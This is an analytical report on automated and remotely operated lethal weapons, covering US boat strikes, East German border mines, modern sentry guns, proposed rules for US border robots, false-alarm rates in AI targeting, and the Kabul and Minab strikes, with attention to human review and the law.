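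The administration argues that boarding does not work. The day after the first strike, Rubio said that cartels expect to lose 2 per cent of their cargo and plan for it, and that "what will stop them is when you blow them up". Earlier SOUTHCOM commanders also complained that most shipments got through, but they gave higher estimates of the share they stopped, with one putting it at about 9 per cent in 2020. They blamed a shortage of ships, aircraft and surveillance, which is a reason to provide more of them.

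There is little evidence that the strikes work better. Pentagon officials called the results "undeniable" in September 2026, according to Seapower. But Donovan had told the Senate in March that he could not point to a percentage fall in American deaths or in the drugs reaching the United States. The inspector general's report cites experts who say traffickers have moved cocaine to land routes and container ships. Coast Guard drug seizures fell by 36 per cent in the six months to March 2026, compared with a year earlier. This could mean that fewer smugglers went to sea, or that fewer ships were there to catch them. The Coast Guard kept about two cutters a day in the area in the spring, down from an average of five in August and September 2025.

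The reduction in cutters matters because an armed drone can follow or destroy a boat but cannot board it. A military that replaces ships with drones therefore loses its ability to arrest people, even if a human crew controls every drone. The Maritime Executive observed that SOUTHCOM's operations tend to be lethal when aircraft act alone and non-lethal when a boarding team is present. In September 2026, Marines boarded two boats that supplied fuel to smugglers in the Pacific, removed the crews, blew up the boats and handed the crews over to Ecuador. In the same month, SOUTHCOM's airstrikes on two boats in the Caribbean killed seven people.

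## Automated guns at borders

In the boat strikes, people appear to have given every order to fire. Decades earlier, devices fixed to a fence on the border between East and West Germany killed people without anyone giving an order at that moment. Armies have since installed guns with much better sensors at other borders, but soldiers still seem to fire them.

### The inner German border

About two and a half million people fled East Germany between 1949 and 1961. The government then built the Berlin Wall and reinforced the rest of its western border, later adding mines and self-firing devices. The best-known self-firing device, the SM-70, was a cone-shaped explosive charge mounted on the fence. Anyone who pulled its tripwire while climbing or cutting the fence set off the charge, which shot steel fragments along the fence line. According to the city of Berlin's page *Border regime*, the authorities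 used mines and self-firing devices on large sections of the inner German border, but not in Berlin itself.

Nobody knows exactly how many people died at East Germany's border. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001) cites an official toll of 264 and a private group's count of 938, and explains that East Germany kept border incidents secret. The Berlin page *Victims of the Wall* counts more than 600, including people who drowned, had accidents or killed themselves when guards caught them. None of these totals shows how many people the automatic devices killed.

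"SM" stands for *Splittermine*, or fragmentation mine. Fragmentation mines killed four of the seven people whose deaths were at issue in the first trial of East German leaders. The Court's judgment describes individual deaths. Hans-Friedrich Franck, aged 26, set off a mine in January 1973, reached West Germany and died of his injuries soon afterwards. Wolfgang Vogler, 25, lay wounded for twenty minutes in July 1974 before guards dragged him to a lorry, and he reached a hospital two hours later. The Court found that the victims were unarmed and threatened nobody.

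These four deaths meet all the conditions for a summary execution by a machine. No person chose the victims or approved killing them, they endangered no one, and there was no armed conflict that could have made them lawful targets. The machine was a wire and an explosive charge, which could not distinguish a refugee from a border guard, so most people would call it a mine rather than an autonomous weapon.

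Even East German law required judgments that a tripwire could not make. It described shooting as the most extreme use of force and allowed it only against serious crimes. Crossing the border illegally counted as a serious crime only in aggravated cases, such as when someone used a weapon. Guards were supposed to preserve life where possible, avoid shooting juveniles and give first aid to the wounded. The leadership overrode these rules with secret orders to stop people by any means.

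After reunification, German courts convicted some of the leaders. In 1993 a Berlin court sentenced Heinz Kessler, the former defence minister, to seven and a half years in prison and his deputy, Fritz Streletz, to five and a half. An appeal court upheld the sentences and classed the crime as intentional homicide committed through other people. Both men had sat on the National Defence Council, whose decisions were needed to issue the border orders. Egon Krenz, East Germany's last Communist party leader, received six and a half years in a separate case.

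The three men complained to the European Court that Germany had punished them for acts that were legal at the time. The Court rejected their complaint in March 2001. It held that the use of mines and automatic-fire systems, "in view of their automatic and indiscriminate effect", flagrantly infringed rights in East Germany's own constitution, as did the categorical orders to the guards. The practice also violated the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which East Germany had ratified in 1974. The Court held that the leaders could not cite a practice they had created as proof that it was lawful.

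Brehm points out that the Court objected to a policy of killing people for crossing, which both the guards and the devices carried out, so the judgment is not a general ban on guns that fire automatically. Later events support her reading. East Germany stopped using the mines and automatic-fire devices in about 1984 but left the guards' orders unchanged. In February 1989, guards shot dead Chris Gueffroy, aged 20, as he tried to climb the Berlin Wall.

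### Modern sentry guns

Modern sentry guns can detect a person long before that person reaches a fence. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, identified only three models in the world, two South Korean and one Israeli. The table adds Israel's Jaguar, a self-driving armed vehicle. The table's other details come from Velez-Green, StrategyPage's *Weapons* (2010) and *'Jaguar'* (2021), an article by the Israeli army (IDF).

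| System | Where armies have used it | Sensors | Gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGR-A1 | Korean border, from 2010; retired by 2017 | Low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors; range of two miles by day, one by night | Light machine gun, effective to 800 metres |
| Super aEgis II | Air bases and other sites in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates | Colour and thermal cameras, laser rangefinder; detects a person at 3 km by day, 2.2 km at night | 12.7 mm machine gun |
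| Roeh-Yoreh (Sentry-Tech) | Towers along the Gaza border | Day and night cameras, radar for fog | 7.62 mm machine gun |
| Jaguar | Patrols along the Gaza border | Dozens of sensors for driving and surveillance | 7.62 mm machine gun |

According to SIPRI, the three fixed guns recognise people mainly by heat and movement and cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. The SGR-A1 can reportedly recognise raised arms as surrender, and the Super aEgis II can sense explosives under a person's outer clothing. Neither function can determine who a person is or why they have come.

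### Can the SGR-A1 fire by itself?

South Korea wanted robots because it had thousands of soldiers watching a border about 250 kilometres long. StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008) reports that the army halted its plans after an early year-long trial in which the sensors failed to detect refugees and North Korean troops.

By July 2010 the army was trying again. Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010) cites a South Korean news agency's report that the army had placed robots at a guard post on the southern side of the demilitarised zone (DMZ), the strip between the two Koreas. The robots had a machine gun and a 40 mm automatic grenade launcher. SIPRI maintains that South Korea never fielded such guns inside the DMZ, because the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons there. Both accounts can be true if the robots stood just outside the zone's southern boundary. SIPRI also says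 the army tested the SGR-A1 in Afghanistan and Iraq.

Sources conflict more seriously over whether a person or the robot fires the gun. Velez-Green cites reports he considers reliable that the SGR-A1 can select and attack people while an operator supervises. The reports come from a California Polytechnic State University study for the US Navy's research office, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and several large news organisations. He also relies on a 2007 interview with Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team that built the robot. Yoo said that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green infers from this that the robot can make the decision.

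Samsung Techwin, the manufacturer, denied that the robot could fire automatically. In 2007 the company told *Popular Science* that a person had to turn a key before pressing the fire button. Its spokesman Huh Kwang-hak said in 2010 that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". Human Rights Watch (2012), which had reason to draw attention to an automatic mode, said the robot fires if a human gives the command. SIPRI reached a similar conclusion in 2017. The robot reportedly alerted an operator, who took control, spoke to the intruder through its loudspeaker and decided whether to shoot. Each robot needed at least two people, an operator and a commander.

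The evidence that a person fired the gun in normal use is stronger. Yoo's remark is ambiguous, since an engineer might say "should" about a feature he had left out on purpose. The news organisations may have repeated one another, so their number adds little. But the manufacturer had a commercial reason to deny an automatic mode, and a gun that already finds and tracks people by itself would need little more than a software change to add one. The gun may therefore have had an automatic mode that was not used, but nobody has shown that it did. None of these accounts records a death.

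Leaving the decision to a human operator did not guarantee an individual assessment either. *South Korea Deploys Killer Robot In DMZ*, a post by shikaisi on the technology site Slashdot, quotes a news article's description of the procedure. If the operator could not identify an intruder through the robot's cameras and microphone, he could order it to fire.

### The Super aEgis II's three modes

There is no such dispute about the Super aEgis II, because its South Korean manufacturer, DODAAM, designed it to operate without a person. In the original version, the gun would detect people, question and warn them through a loudspeaker, and then shoot. SIPRI reports that prospective customers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. DODAAM then gave the gun three modes:

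- an operator enters a password to unlock the gun and then fires it manually;
- the gun fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it;
- the gun fires by itself with nobody supervising it in real time.

According to DODAAM, which sells the gun, all its customers had chosen the first mode. An outsider would struggle to check this, because the settings of a gun at an air base in Qatar are not public. Still, the customers' request suggests that armed forces that wanted to buy a robot gun did not trust it to shoot people unaided, even at guarded sites. SIPRI does not report that a Super aEgis II has killed anyone.

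### Israel's guns at Gaza

Israel's Roeh-Yoreh ("sees-shoots") guns stand on armoured towers about fifteen feet tall. According to StrategyPage, the army introduced them after militants attacked border patrols, killing soldiers and kidnapping one. In a description quoted in Schneier's *Robotic Guns* (2007), ground sensors and aircraft help to locate a target, and an operator in a command centre pushes a button to fire once someone has verified the target and authorised the attack. Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* also describes observers who activate the guns from a command centre.

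One such centre was at Nahal Oz, where Michigan Public's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* (2016) found soldiers watching screens around the clock in a windowless room. They could see farmers leading donkeys and a family slowly repairing a damaged house. Video gives soldiers far more context than a heat sensor does, but a soldier who has watched a farmer for weeks may still not recognise him when he walks towards the fence.

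These accounts record deaths from only one of the four systems, Roeh-Yoreh. JMCC, a Palestinian media organisation, relayed a *Jerusalem Post* report that the army had used the system one December against four men approaching the border from Gaza. The gun killed two of them and wounded a third, and soldiers then directed an attack helicopter to the scene. The report described the men as terrorists trying to infiltrate Israel. Whether the shooting was lawful depends on who they were and what they were doing. Soldiers operated the gun, so it was not a killing by an autonomous weapon.

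The Jaguar moves more autonomously, planning its own route, avoiding obstacles and driving itself to a charging point. Israel Hayom's *IAI unveils armed robot to patrol volatile borders* (2021) notes that the people who try to cross this border include "desperate laborers" as well as militants.

Sources disagree about whether the Jaguar can fire its gun autonomously. EurAsian Times describes fire control as "purely manual", and Shephard's *Jaguar prowls into action* reports that soldiers control the gun from a remote command post. But StrategyPage's *Armor* (2021) asserts that the army can program the vehicle to fire autonomously in certain situations. The army calls the Jaguar "semi-autonomous", but this could refer to the driving alone. The first two sources may be describing the normal procedure, and StrategyPage a capability. There is no recorded case of a Jaguar shooting someone autonomously,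 or of one killing anyone under remote control.

All these accounts predate the war that began in October 2023, so they are not evidence of how Israel has operated its border guns since then.

### Treating everyone inside a zone as hostile

The case for letting such guns fire by themselves usually depends on an exclusion zone, an area that people must not enter. According to Velez-Green, Samsung's software classed everyone the SGR-A1 detected in the DMZ as hostile. Brehm quotes Yoo's summary of the rule: "When you cross the line, you're automatically an enemy." According to Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*, anyone detected there is presumed hostile, and the robot then asks them for an access code.

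Under this rule, planners have already decided that everyone inside the boundary is hostile. This removes the hardest part of the engineering, because the machine can be used even if it cannot tell a soldier from a shepherd. It only has to detect a warm human shape and calculate whether that shape is inside the boundary.

Brehm mainly objects that crossing a line is not a threat to life. Under law-enforcement rules, a state may fence off an airfield, a power station or even an armoury and arrest people who climb in, but she argues that killing them to keep them out would be grossly disproportionate. In the Cyprus buffer zone, for example, Turkish or Turkish Cypriot forces killed a Greek Cypriot guard who had crossed the ceasefire line to greet his counterpart, and a demonstrator who was climbing a flagpole. The European Court found that the killings violated the right to life, even though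 both victims had chosen to enter a forbidden area.

Brehm does not think human rights law completely rules out automated killing zones. In *Paşa and Erkan Erol v. Turkey* (2006), a boy followed his sheep into a minefield around a police or military station and lost a leg. The European Court accepted that the mines were there to protect the security forces. But it held that a fence, warning signs and a warning to the nearby village were clearly insufficient, especially as the minefield was on the village's grazing land. A state that uses a weapon with such a broad trigger must therefore keep out anyone who could set it off but whom it may not lawfully kill. Brehm doubts that many states could do this in practice.

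Better recognition software would solve only part of the problem. A gun that could reliably recognize children and shepherds would not have harmed Erkan Erol, but human rights law would still require an individual assessment of anyone else who walked in, including criminals.

Armed-conflict rules are more permissive, and Brehm accepts that they would presumably govern a sentry gun around a military base in an area of active fighting. But even in war, crossing a line is not always enough to justify lethal force. She cites the Red Cross commentary on prisoner-of-war camps, under which guards may be entitled to shoot a prisoner who crosses an established "death line" as an extreme measure, after a warning, but "fire may not be opened automatically".

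### A defector, a migrant and a farmer

A North Korean soldier might cross the DMZ at night to defect. Such crossings are rare, and Velez-Green notes that most refugees take a long route through China, Laos and Thailand instead. But Brehm cites a soldier who walked across in 2015, and a South Korean civilian, wanted by police for assault, who crossed in the other direction. The defector wears an enemy uniform and may carry a rifle. If armed-conflict rules apply, he is a lawful target until he surrenders, so it might be lawful for an automated gun to shoot him while he was still creeping through the undergrowth, even though he would die because he had tried to defect.

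A defector's best hope is that someone asks him what he wants. He doesn't know the access code, and he may not raise his arms until he is close to the South Korean post, for fear that guards on his own side will see him. An operator with a loudspeaker could tell him to stop and put down his weapon, then send soldiers to fetch him. If the gun had an automatic mode, he would have to surrender in the way its programmers expected and within the time they had allowed. South Korea might accept the risk of shooting a defector to deter an invasion.

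A migrant who climbs a border fence to look for work is an easier case. He is unarmed, is not at war with the state, and threatens nobody. Even if the sensor correctly identifies him as crossing illegally, that is no ground for shooting him. The people who died on the East German fence were also crossing illegally. Improving the machine cannot make this killing lawful, because the error is in the rule that allows people to be shot for crossing.

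Brehm describes reports that Israel had linked remote-controlled guns, ground sensors and drones to create "automated kill zones" up to 1,500 metres deep along the Gaza fence. Despite the name, soldiers reportedly fired the guns from control rooms. The zones were on the Palestinian side and their boundaries there were not clearly marked or fenced, so a farmer could enter one without crossing the border. Brehm cites the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem, which reported that the dangerous areas covered about 35 per cent of Gaza's farmland and suspected that soldiers had permission to shoot anyone who entered.

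A farmer whose field lies inside an exclusion zone has an obvious peaceful reason to be there. Under law-enforcement rules, soldiers may not shoot him unless he threatens someone's life. Under armed-conflict rules, he is a civilian, and a treaty provision that Brehm cites requires an attacker who is in doubt to presume that a person is a civilian. The exclusion zone reverses this presumption by treating his presence as proof that he is a fighter.

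Defenders of automated guns in the DMZ are right that location matters, since presuming that people are hostile is more reasonable where almost nobody lives or works. But the area must actually be that empty, and the state must keep it that way. A soldier who applies this presumption is better than a machine only if he makes an exception for someone who appears to be a civilian, such as a man with a hoe.

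### Border policing in the United States and India

The machines that now patrol the US border with Mexico are mostly for surveillance. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses unarmed towers with cameras and radar, and software that distinguishes people from animals and vehicles and alerts an agent. CBP has also tested four-legged robots, often called robot dogs, for patrols. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Regulating Use of Mobile Sentry Devices by U.S. Customs and Border Protection*, these robots were also unarmed, but their manufacturer was working with another company to mount weapons on the same kind of robot.

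India's army has presented Silent Sentry, a surveillance robot that runs on a rail along a border fence and carries cameras but no gun. Indian developers have separately proposed machine guns with AI targeting for border posts. A proposal or trial does not show that such a gun is in use at the border, let alone that it may fire without approval.

Unarmed machines can still contribute to a death, for instance by directing armed officers to someone they then shoot, but they can also save lives. The Federation cites an American Civil Liberties Union report on migrant deaths between 2010 and 2021 that involved on-duty CBP staff. Medical emergencies that began before an agent arrived caused 22 per cent of these deaths, and a robot might have found some of these people sooner. But 44 per cent resulted from chases by car or on foot, which robots could make more common.

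### The proposed rules for US border robots

The Federation is concerned that the United States has rules for armed robots in war but none for robots on border patrol. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, assumes that the weapons will be used against enemy combatants. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CBP, has rules against bias in risk-assessment software, but the Federation found no federal regulation on how CBP may use uncrewed vehicles, whether an agent steers them or they move by themselves.

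The Federation argues that extending the Pentagon's policy to the border would not help much, because a robot could kill someone on a routine patrol without violating the directive, provided a human had "meaningful control" at the time. The directive actually requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the argument holds under either standard, because both cover how people should supervise a weapon and not when an officer may shoot a migrant. Other rules, including the US Constitution and CBP's own policy on force, do restrict when officers may shoot, so the gap in the rules for autonomous weapons does not make such a killing legal.

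The Federation proposes a new chapter in CBP's use-of-force policy, based on the presumption that everyone a robot meets is a non-combatant. This is the opposite of the presumption in the DMZ. Its main rules are:

- no force by a robot can ever count as "reasonable", even if an agent controls the robot completely;
- a robot may not shoot, use pepper spray, strike anyone or stop a vehicle;
- it may not detain, arrest or threaten people;
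- it must stay at least two feet from people who are not authorised to operate it;
- it may deliver aid or connect someone to an agent by sound or video.

Under the instructions, a robot dog that brings water should sit with its legs beneath it, play reassuring messages in several languages, and drop the package without touching anyone. The Federation wants these rules in force before the robots leave testing, because an agency could buy an unarmed robot and add a weapon later. Many manufacturers forbid customers to use their robots to harm people, but the Federation notes that manufacturers cannot enforce this.

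The ban on force applies to remote-controlled robots as well as autonomous ones, which avoids arguments about how autonomous a particular machine is. It would also prevent an agent from using a robot to stop a gunman, even where the law would allow the agent to shoot him. The proposal makes no exception for such cases, though this would probably matter little on an ordinary patrol because agents would keep their own weapons.

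A larger weakness is that the proposed chapter's definition covers only mobile surveillance devices, such as robot dogs, drones and self-driving cars. If CBP mounted a remote-controlled gun on a fixed tower, as Israel did at Gaza, the rules would not apply.

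## Whether a machine or a distant operator can tell who may lawfully be killed

A sentry gun or armed drone can detect a person long before anyone knows whether shooting him would be lawful. Claims about the accuracy of targeting software often conflate three tasks: detecting an object, classifying it, and judging whether a state may kill this person in these circumstances. Software is good at detection and less reliable at classification, and nobody has publicly shown that it can make the legal judgment.

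### Detecting, classifying and judging

The war with Iran in 2026 showed how many possible targets software can now produce. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets. The Decoder reports that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model built into it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. This figure does not show how many of the suggestions were right.

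Public figures on accuracy are scarce and old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Image recognition has improved since then, so the software is probably more accurate now. But a Ukrainian drone developer told the same outlet in 2026 that automatic targeting still catches fewer than half of targets, because they are camouflaged.

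Visual classification works only if the categories look different. A tank looks different from a bus, but residents of the coasts of Colombia and Ecuador told The New York Times that traffickers and fishermen use small boats that are "often indistinguishable". Isacson and Walsh, who quote this, also cite local people who say that a boat may carry drugs on the way out and passengers on the way back. If boats differ only in what their crews were hired to do that day, a sharper camera will not help tell them apart.

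Whether someone may lawfully be killed depends on facts that an image may not show, such as what the person intends and whether officers could arrest him. Even a language model with perfect legal reasoning could not identify the people on a boat from a blurred heat image, and neither could a pilot looking at the same image from a base on land.

A SOUTHCOM spokesperson told theiceman that every person killed in the boat strikes was "an affiliated member of a Designated Terrorist Organization" who was carrying illicit material, but offered no names or evidence. But when someone at a classified briefing asked Rear Admiral Brian Bennett whether any of the 11 people on the first boat could have been victims of human trafficking, he replied, "They could be," according to two people who were there.

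### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate system will be wrong about most of what it flags if the thing it looks for is rare enough. In an invented example, 10,000 small boats cross a stretch of sea and 100 of them carry drugs. A system flags 90 per cent of the boats with drugs and 5 per cent of the others. A human reviewer then removes 80 per cent of the false flags and keeps every true one. Of the 189 boats still flagged, 99 carry no drugs.

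| | Boats | System's flags | Flags left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| With drugs | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Without drugs | 9,900 | 495 | 99 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 | 189 |
| Share of flags that are correct | | 15% | 48% |

The share of flags that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the proportion of boats with drugs, *s* is the share of those boats that the system catches, and *f* is the share of innocent boats that it flags by mistake. With *p* at 0.01, *s* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.05, about 15 per cent of flags are correct. The figure is low mainly because so few boats carry drugs that the 5 per cent of innocent boats flagged by mistake outnumber the 90 per cent of drug boats that the system catches.

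The reviewer in this example never discards a true flag, so she is better than any real reviewer. If a military still fired on all 189 boats, with four people aboard each, it would kill 396 people on boats without drugs.

The system would have to cut its false flags from 5 per cent of innocent boats to about 0.05 per cent for 95 per cent of its flags to be correct without a reviewer. Good intelligence can achieve much of this improvement more easily. If informants narrow the search to 1,000 boats that include the same 100 smugglers, 67 per cent of the system's flags are correct before review and 91 per cent afterwards. A claim that software is "90 per cent accurate" therefore means little unless its makers disclose which boats it screened.

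### What a correct flag permits

Correctly flagging a boat shows only that it is carrying drugs, which under law-enforcement rules justifies arresting the crew but not killing them. Volker Türk has demanded that the United States prevent such killings "whatever the criminal conduct alleged" against the people aboard, according to the shipping news site gCaptain.

Those rules require an immediate threat to life, which is much rarer than smuggling. Isacson and Walsh cite a 2025 article in the *Federal Sentencing Reporter* on the 455 suspected traffickers whom US authorities detained at sea in an average year. They were "almost always unarmed".

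Suppose one of the 10,000 invented boats carries a gunman who is about to shoot someone, and a threat detector has the same error rates as the drug detector. The detector would probably flag his boat, but it would also raise about 500 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 500 would be right. A weapon that fired on every alarm would kill innocent people almost every time.

Cocaine on a boat also does not show that the crew belongs to one of the groups with which the US government says it is at war. Several of the early boats came from the Venezuelan state of Sucre. An organised crime researcher cited by Isacson and Walsh says the main smuggling networks there are local gangs that are not on the US government's list. Those gangs had driven out Tren de Aragua, which is on the list.

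### How often the Coast Guard finds no drugs

The US Coast Guard gave Senator Rand Paul figures on how often people suspect the wrong boat, in a letter that Malashenko (2025) reproduces in *Fact Check*. The figures cover suspected smuggling vessels heading towards the United States that Coast Guard ships and boats stopped between 1 September 2024 and 7 October 2025.

| Area | Vessels stopped | No contraband | No contraband and no apparent federal crime |
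|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 212 | 41 (19%) | 24 (11%) |
| Caribbean | 69 | 14 (20%) | 11 (16%) |
| Off Venezuela | 14 | 3 (21%) | 2 (14%) |

The last row has too few cases to support a reliable percentage. The Coast Guard used warning or disabling fire, or other non-lethal force, 105 times during these months and never used lethal force.

Earlier official figures show a higher share of empty boats. Putterman (2025), in *Is Rand Paul right that a quarter of Coast Guard searches*, cites a Coast Guard report that crews disrupted drug runs in 91 of 125 interdictions, or 73 per cent, in the 2024 fiscal year. Some of the others may have involved smugglers who threw their cargo overboard before the officers arrived, so finding no drugs on a boat does not prove that its crew was innocent.

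These figures also do not show how many smugglers got through. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in January 2026 that Coast Guard officials did not think their main measure of drug interdiction assessed the work well.

If the military had chosen its first 74 targets as accurately as the Coast Guard chose boats to board, about 14 would have had no drugs. This is only an illustration, because the military may select boats differently, and the public cannot tell how. It may wait for stronger intelligence before it fires, as some experts Putterman consulted suggested. It may also strike boats that are too far from any ship to be boarded, and it could know less about those boats.

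The Coast Guard can also act on weaker suspicions, because a fisherman stopped by mistake loses only an hour and perhaps an engine. An error rate of one in five is tolerable for searches but would be appalling for missiles, so the boarding figures are no excuse for a similar rate in the strikes. They do show that officers with decades of practice in these waters, and good reason to avoid wasted trips, still stop many boats with nothing illegal on board.

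Reporters have found people among the dead who may have been in that position. Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo, two men from a fishing village in Trinidad, had been working in Venezuela and told their wives they were coming home by boat. They died in a strike on 14 October 2025. Their families' account does not establish what else the boat was carrying, but even if it carried cocaine, being aboard would not make a passenger a smuggler.

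### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, an American drone team followed a white Toyota Corolla around Kabul for about eight hours. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and the US military had intelligence that another attack might come in a car of that kind. The team watched the driver stop at a building it associated with Islamic State, and later saw men load containers that it took for explosives.

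The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers probably held water. The missile killed him and nine others, seven of them children. The Pentagon defended the strike at first but admitted less than three weeks later that it had been a mistake.

The US Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of law. Once the team believed Ahmadi was a bomber, each ordinary errand seemed to confirm it. The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, but the inspector general thought a viewer would have noticed the child only by looking for one. He recommended having a separate group challenge the strike team's assumptions.

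People made this mistake, and they were working in much better conditions than a sentry or a patrol usually has, with hours of live video in daylight. More footage made them more confident but no more accurate, because it could not show what was in the containers.

### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. According to Iranian officials, it killed more than 150 people, including about 120 schoolchildren. Other Iranian figures are higher.

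The missile seems to have hit the building its users aimed at, and the error was in identifying the target. The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission found the school building to be "the intended point of impact", and did not accept that a strike on a neighbouring Iranian Revolutionary Guard base had gone astray.

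The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building a military target when it was still part of the base. Just Security notes that satellite images showed how the site changed between 2013 and 2016, when the school acquired its own fence, bright paint and playgrounds. The label stayed the same. People then missed several chances to correct it:

- In 2019, an analyst wrote a note about the changes, but the people choosing targets never saw it because their systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder relays.
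- A separate surveillance tool also detected the changes, and its findings never reached the targeting database.
- The platform for preparing targets displayed alerts that old intelligence needed checking. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored them for "expediency" (an account relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)).

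The UN mission added that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was there, and had failed to verify it. According to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the mission considered this more than "mere negligence" and concluded that the United States had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The claim about a commander and the outdated label are different explanations for the strike, but both could be true.

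It is much less clear whether AI contributed. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that military investigators, who had provisionally blamed outdated data, were also examining whether AI was at fault. US Central Command would not tell reporters whether AI had played a part, according to a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said the base was a fixed target, the kind that analysts list years in advance and military lawyers review. Human reviewers should have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike. On this account, software could have prevented the attack by comparing old and new satellite images, or simply by searching the internet, where the school appeared in Iranian business listings.

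This account is plausible, and the later reports about the 2019 note and the ignored alerts support it. But a human mistake in an old list does not explain why the school was attacked on the first day. Maven can rank targets as well as find them, and it might have moved a wrong entry up the list. The speed it made possible might also be why nobody checked the entry. No public finding confirms or rules out either possibility.

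The Pentagon's full investigation might settle the matter, but the Pentagon does not appear to have released it. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon would withhold it until after the November midterm elections.

Kabul and Minab suggest different uses for machines. In Kabul, a program that recognised children might have interrupted the attack, while better recognition of cars and containers would have changed little. In Minab, machines produced correct warnings, but people either did not receive them or set them aside. Nothing would have stopped an autonomous weapon connected to the same database from striking the school unless someone had programmed it to hold fire when a target's label was old. Such mistakes also increase with the number of targets. If 1 per cent of 1,000 suggested targets are wrong,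 a military that strikes them all in a day hits ten wrong places.

### Surrender, injury and duress

Distant operators can recognise surrender when the signal is clear and they are willing to accept it. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers waved white cloth at an unarmed US Navy drone that was directing a battleship's guns, and the operators understood that they were surrendering. In July 2025, a Ukrainian brigade said it had used only drones and ground robots to capture Russian soldiers, after one of them held up a piece of cardboard asking to surrender.

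Designers are unlikely to have included a cardboard sign in a list of approved signals. Current AI models can read handwriting and could probably interpret the message from a clear colour picture. A thermal camera at night might show only a man holding a flat object, because ink is usually at the same temperature as the card. Software that recognises raised arms could also overlook a man who has a broken arm or needs both hands to hold on to a capsized boat.

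A machine or operator that recognises a signal of surrender must also apply the right rule to it. In February 2007, the crew of a US Apache helicopter in Iraq reported that two men wanted to surrender. According to a military log that WikiLeaks later published, a lawyer advised that people could not surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed them. The crew understood the signal but followed a bad rule. A machine programmed with that rule would do the same to everyone who tried to surrender to it.

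Injury is harder to detect from above than from the ground, where someone can go closer, shout, or see blood. A wounded fighter lying still may look like one who is hiding, and a man crawling away may be trying to reach a medic or a rifle. Heat, movement and posture can narrow the possibilities, but under armed-conflict rules, whether anyone may shoot either man depends on which possibility is true.

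Duress may leave no visible sign. Eduard Hidalgo, a 46-year-old Venezuelan fisherman who died in one of the boat strikes, had made a few drug runs, and a friend told the Associated Press that local criminal bosses then "forced" him to continue. A court could have tested that claim. From a drone, a man steering a boat because someone has threatened his children looks the same as a man doing it for money. Neither may be killed for smuggling, so the difference matters to the operator only if the operation is really a punishment.

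### A test against people

To show that a machine does better than people, its makers would have to test both on the same cases. A score on a set of labelled photographs is not enough, because it measures only classification, and such sets usually contain far more targets than a real patrol would meet.

Coast Guard boardings would be a practical first test. Before each boarding, a machine and a drone crew could separately record what they believe is on the boat, who is aboard and whether anyone is armed. The officers who board would then check those judgments. The sample would also need to include boats that nobody had suspected, to measure how often the machine flags fishermen.

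Such a test would need many cases. If a machine makes no serious mistake in *n* independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. A machine with a perfect record on 212 boats could still have an error rate of about 1.4 per cent. To show that it would wrongly attack fewer than one boat in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 boats without a mistake.

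Real boardings would include very few gunmen, surrenders or captives, so testers would have to stage these with actors, at night and in rough seas, using signals the designers had not seen. Independent lawyers would need to agree beforehand on when force would be lawful. Testers should count wrongful attacks separately from missed threats, because a system can reduce either error by making more of the other.

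The comparison between machines and distant operators should also include boarding parties. A machine might interpret a thermal image more accurately than a tired drone crew, but an officer who comes alongside and asks the helmsman who hired him could still learn more than the image shows.

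## One supervisor for many machines: how much review is left

Militaries are preparing for one person to supervise many armed machines and approve or reject each attack, whereas an officer who boards a suspect boat deals with one crew at a time. The supervisor may decide on every attack and still have too little time to examine most of them.

### Why one person would run many machines

One reason to assign many machines to one supervisor is a shortage of people. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that outnumbered Ukraine increasingly holds its front line with machines. The US Army has more drones than people trained to fly them, according to Halldale's *US Army Drone Supply Outpaces Its Trained Operators*. If every drone needs its own pilot, an army that has run out of pilots gains little by buying more drones.

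There is also a tactical reason to have one person supervise many machines. Jensen (2026) argues in *The Art of Swarming* that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to gather forces in one place, and that drone swarms could make attacking possible again. A hundred separate pilots would find it very hard to coordinate a swarm of a hundred drones.

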